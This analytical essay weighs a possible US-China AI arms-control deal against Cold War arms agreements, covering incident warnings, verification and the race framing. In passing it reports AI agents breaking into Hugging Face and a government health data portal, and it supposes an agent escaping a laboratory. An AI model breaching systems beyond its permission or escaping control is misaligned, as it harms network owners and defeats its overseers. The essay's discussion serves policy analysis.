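The American and Chinese armed forces both want to use more AI. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. An officer who has seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is "involved" in the decision but may not control it.

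Bessent saw no conflict between this agreement and the race. In the same interview he said the United States "must stay ahead" and that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If such an agent got into a Chinese network, the United States would have to warn China.

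### Two offers that failed

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. The authority would send inspectors into every country, and no government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

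The Soviet government wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further.

The plan covered an entire industry, and its checks meant letting foreigners into a secretive state. It also required the weaker side to stop first, while the stronger side kept its advantage until the end. Beijing objected to Amodei's slowdown proposal for a similar reason, since he wanted to combine it with tighter chip controls.

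Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon mission, made at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, failed differently. Khrushchev never formally accepted. His son Sergei later said that Khrushchev had resisted earlier approaches because working together would have shown the Americans how few missiles he had, but that he was becoming more open to the idea by that autumn. Kennedy died in November, and Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. Neither country had much to fear if the offer failed, because each could go to the Moon alone and a shared landing would have given neither the prestige of winning.

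### Two agreements that worked

American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. They could not agree on underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In July 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

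The governments had become more willing to agree because fallout from tests had turned up in milk and in children's teeth, and because the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two powers close to nuclear war. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea was narrower still. American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan within two days. Either navy could have started a war by accident. The agreement required captains to keep a safe distance, use common signals and avoid simulating attacks on each other's ships, but it didn't limit the size of either fleet. Each crew could see whether the other was obeying, and naval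 officers met regularly to go through complaints.

China and the United States have a similar arrangement. Their naval officers met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit to review how both sides were following their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

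The successful agreements dealt with a danger both sides feared, covered a narrow subject and let each side check on the other. Some possible agreements on AI meet these conditions much better than others.

| Subject | Do both sides fear it? | Is it narrow? | Can each check the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Hardly, but neither has much to gain from cheating |
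| Warnings about AI incidents | Mostly | Only if they agree on what counts | Partly, because a country can detect attacks on its own networks |
| Humans in "major military actions" | Partly | No, since nobody has defined "major" | Hardly, because the software inside a weapon is hidden |
| Speed limits on AI that improves itself | Disputed | No | Very hard, because data centres look alike from outside |

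The Americans and the Chinese have partly switched positions on runaway AI since the Geneva talks in 2024, when the Americans worried about it and the Chinese delegates did not. In May 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, researchers at a leading Chinese foreign policy institute warned about losing control of AI and cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how fast the technology was advancing. That September, Trump called the idea of machines taking over "a hoax". Both governments worry about cyberattacks, including accidental ones, which is probably why they agreed on an incident channel first.

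Experts who spoke to VOA suggested limiting the channel to certain kinds of incidents. Paul Triolo thought one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent that gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under either rule, a country would usually notice if its rival had failed to warn it. It would be much less likely to learn of an agent that escaped inside a foreign laboratory and did no damage abroad.

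Agreements can be useful even when nobody can check them. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants software to start a nuclear war, so each has its own reason to keep the promise made in Lima. But the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections either, and the Soviet Union broke it. A limit on self-improving AI would resemble that treaty more than the Lima promise, because a country could gain a lead by cheating. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, expects secrecy, problems with verification and a lack of trust to hold back cooperation on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons.

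The negotiators of 1963 made progress by leaving out what they could not check. For AI, that would mean starting with incidents that cross borders and models that anyone can test, and leaving secret training runs for later. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends the even more modest step of regular meetings between technical experts, in which neither side has to trade concessions.

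Unlike the navies, the two governments also have no obvious person to call about AI. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need rules making its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, and the US review of frontier models is voluntary and contested, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In China, the report says, at least seven ministries and agencies, as well as the army, have a stake in AI, but none is clearly in charge of judging the risks. Trump's preference for voluntary rules therefore weakens his agreement with Xi, because American officials can't warn China about an accident that an American company hasn't reported to them.

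### Does talk of a race help or hurt?

Critics of the race framing worry that it undermines people in China who want stronger safety measures. A Chinese official who proposes caution has to answer colleagues who can quote American leaders promising to keep China behind. There is some evidence that American motives are already viewed with suspicion in China. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead. Anyone who believes this will see little reason to make concessions.

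Despite years of race talk, Chinese and American experts have quietly continued to discuss loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks at unofficial meetings, according to a speaker in a document from Tsinghua CISS. Nobody has measured how much more influence the Chinese participants would have if American leaders spoke differently.

The opposite argument is that rivals bargain seriously only when they feel competitive pressure. China's change of attitude after 2024 seems to support this, because the two governments resumed talks after American companies had made frightening progress. But Mythos showed both an American lead and a danger, and either could explain its effect. The Chinese researchers who cited it wrote about managing a shared risk, which suggests the danger mattered to them at least as much as the lead.

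The Cold War cases also count against relying on pressure alone. The Soviet Union was under enormous pressure in 1946, when only America had the bomb, and responded by building its own. Pressure did lead to a treaty after the crisis of 1962, but that crisis had frightened both sides. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thinks competition makes cooperation on AI harder, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

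Kennedy's example suggests that leaders can compete hard and still choose their words with care. In a speech in June 1963, he asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union and promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev let Soviet newspapers print the speech, and negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty the following month. Kennedy did not cancel any missiles or slow the Apollo program to get the treaty. However, the memory of the Cuban missile crisis may have mattered more than anything he said.

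At a White House press conference after the trip, Trump announced the "joint guardrails" and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", so talk of a race does not prevent every agreement. It does make some harder. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, argue that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss. A leader who says that the country in front should not "open it up" can agree to send warnings, but will find it hard to accept inspectors. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models would be harder to accept than warnings but easier than inspections, because American experts would have to show their Chinese counterparts some of what they know.
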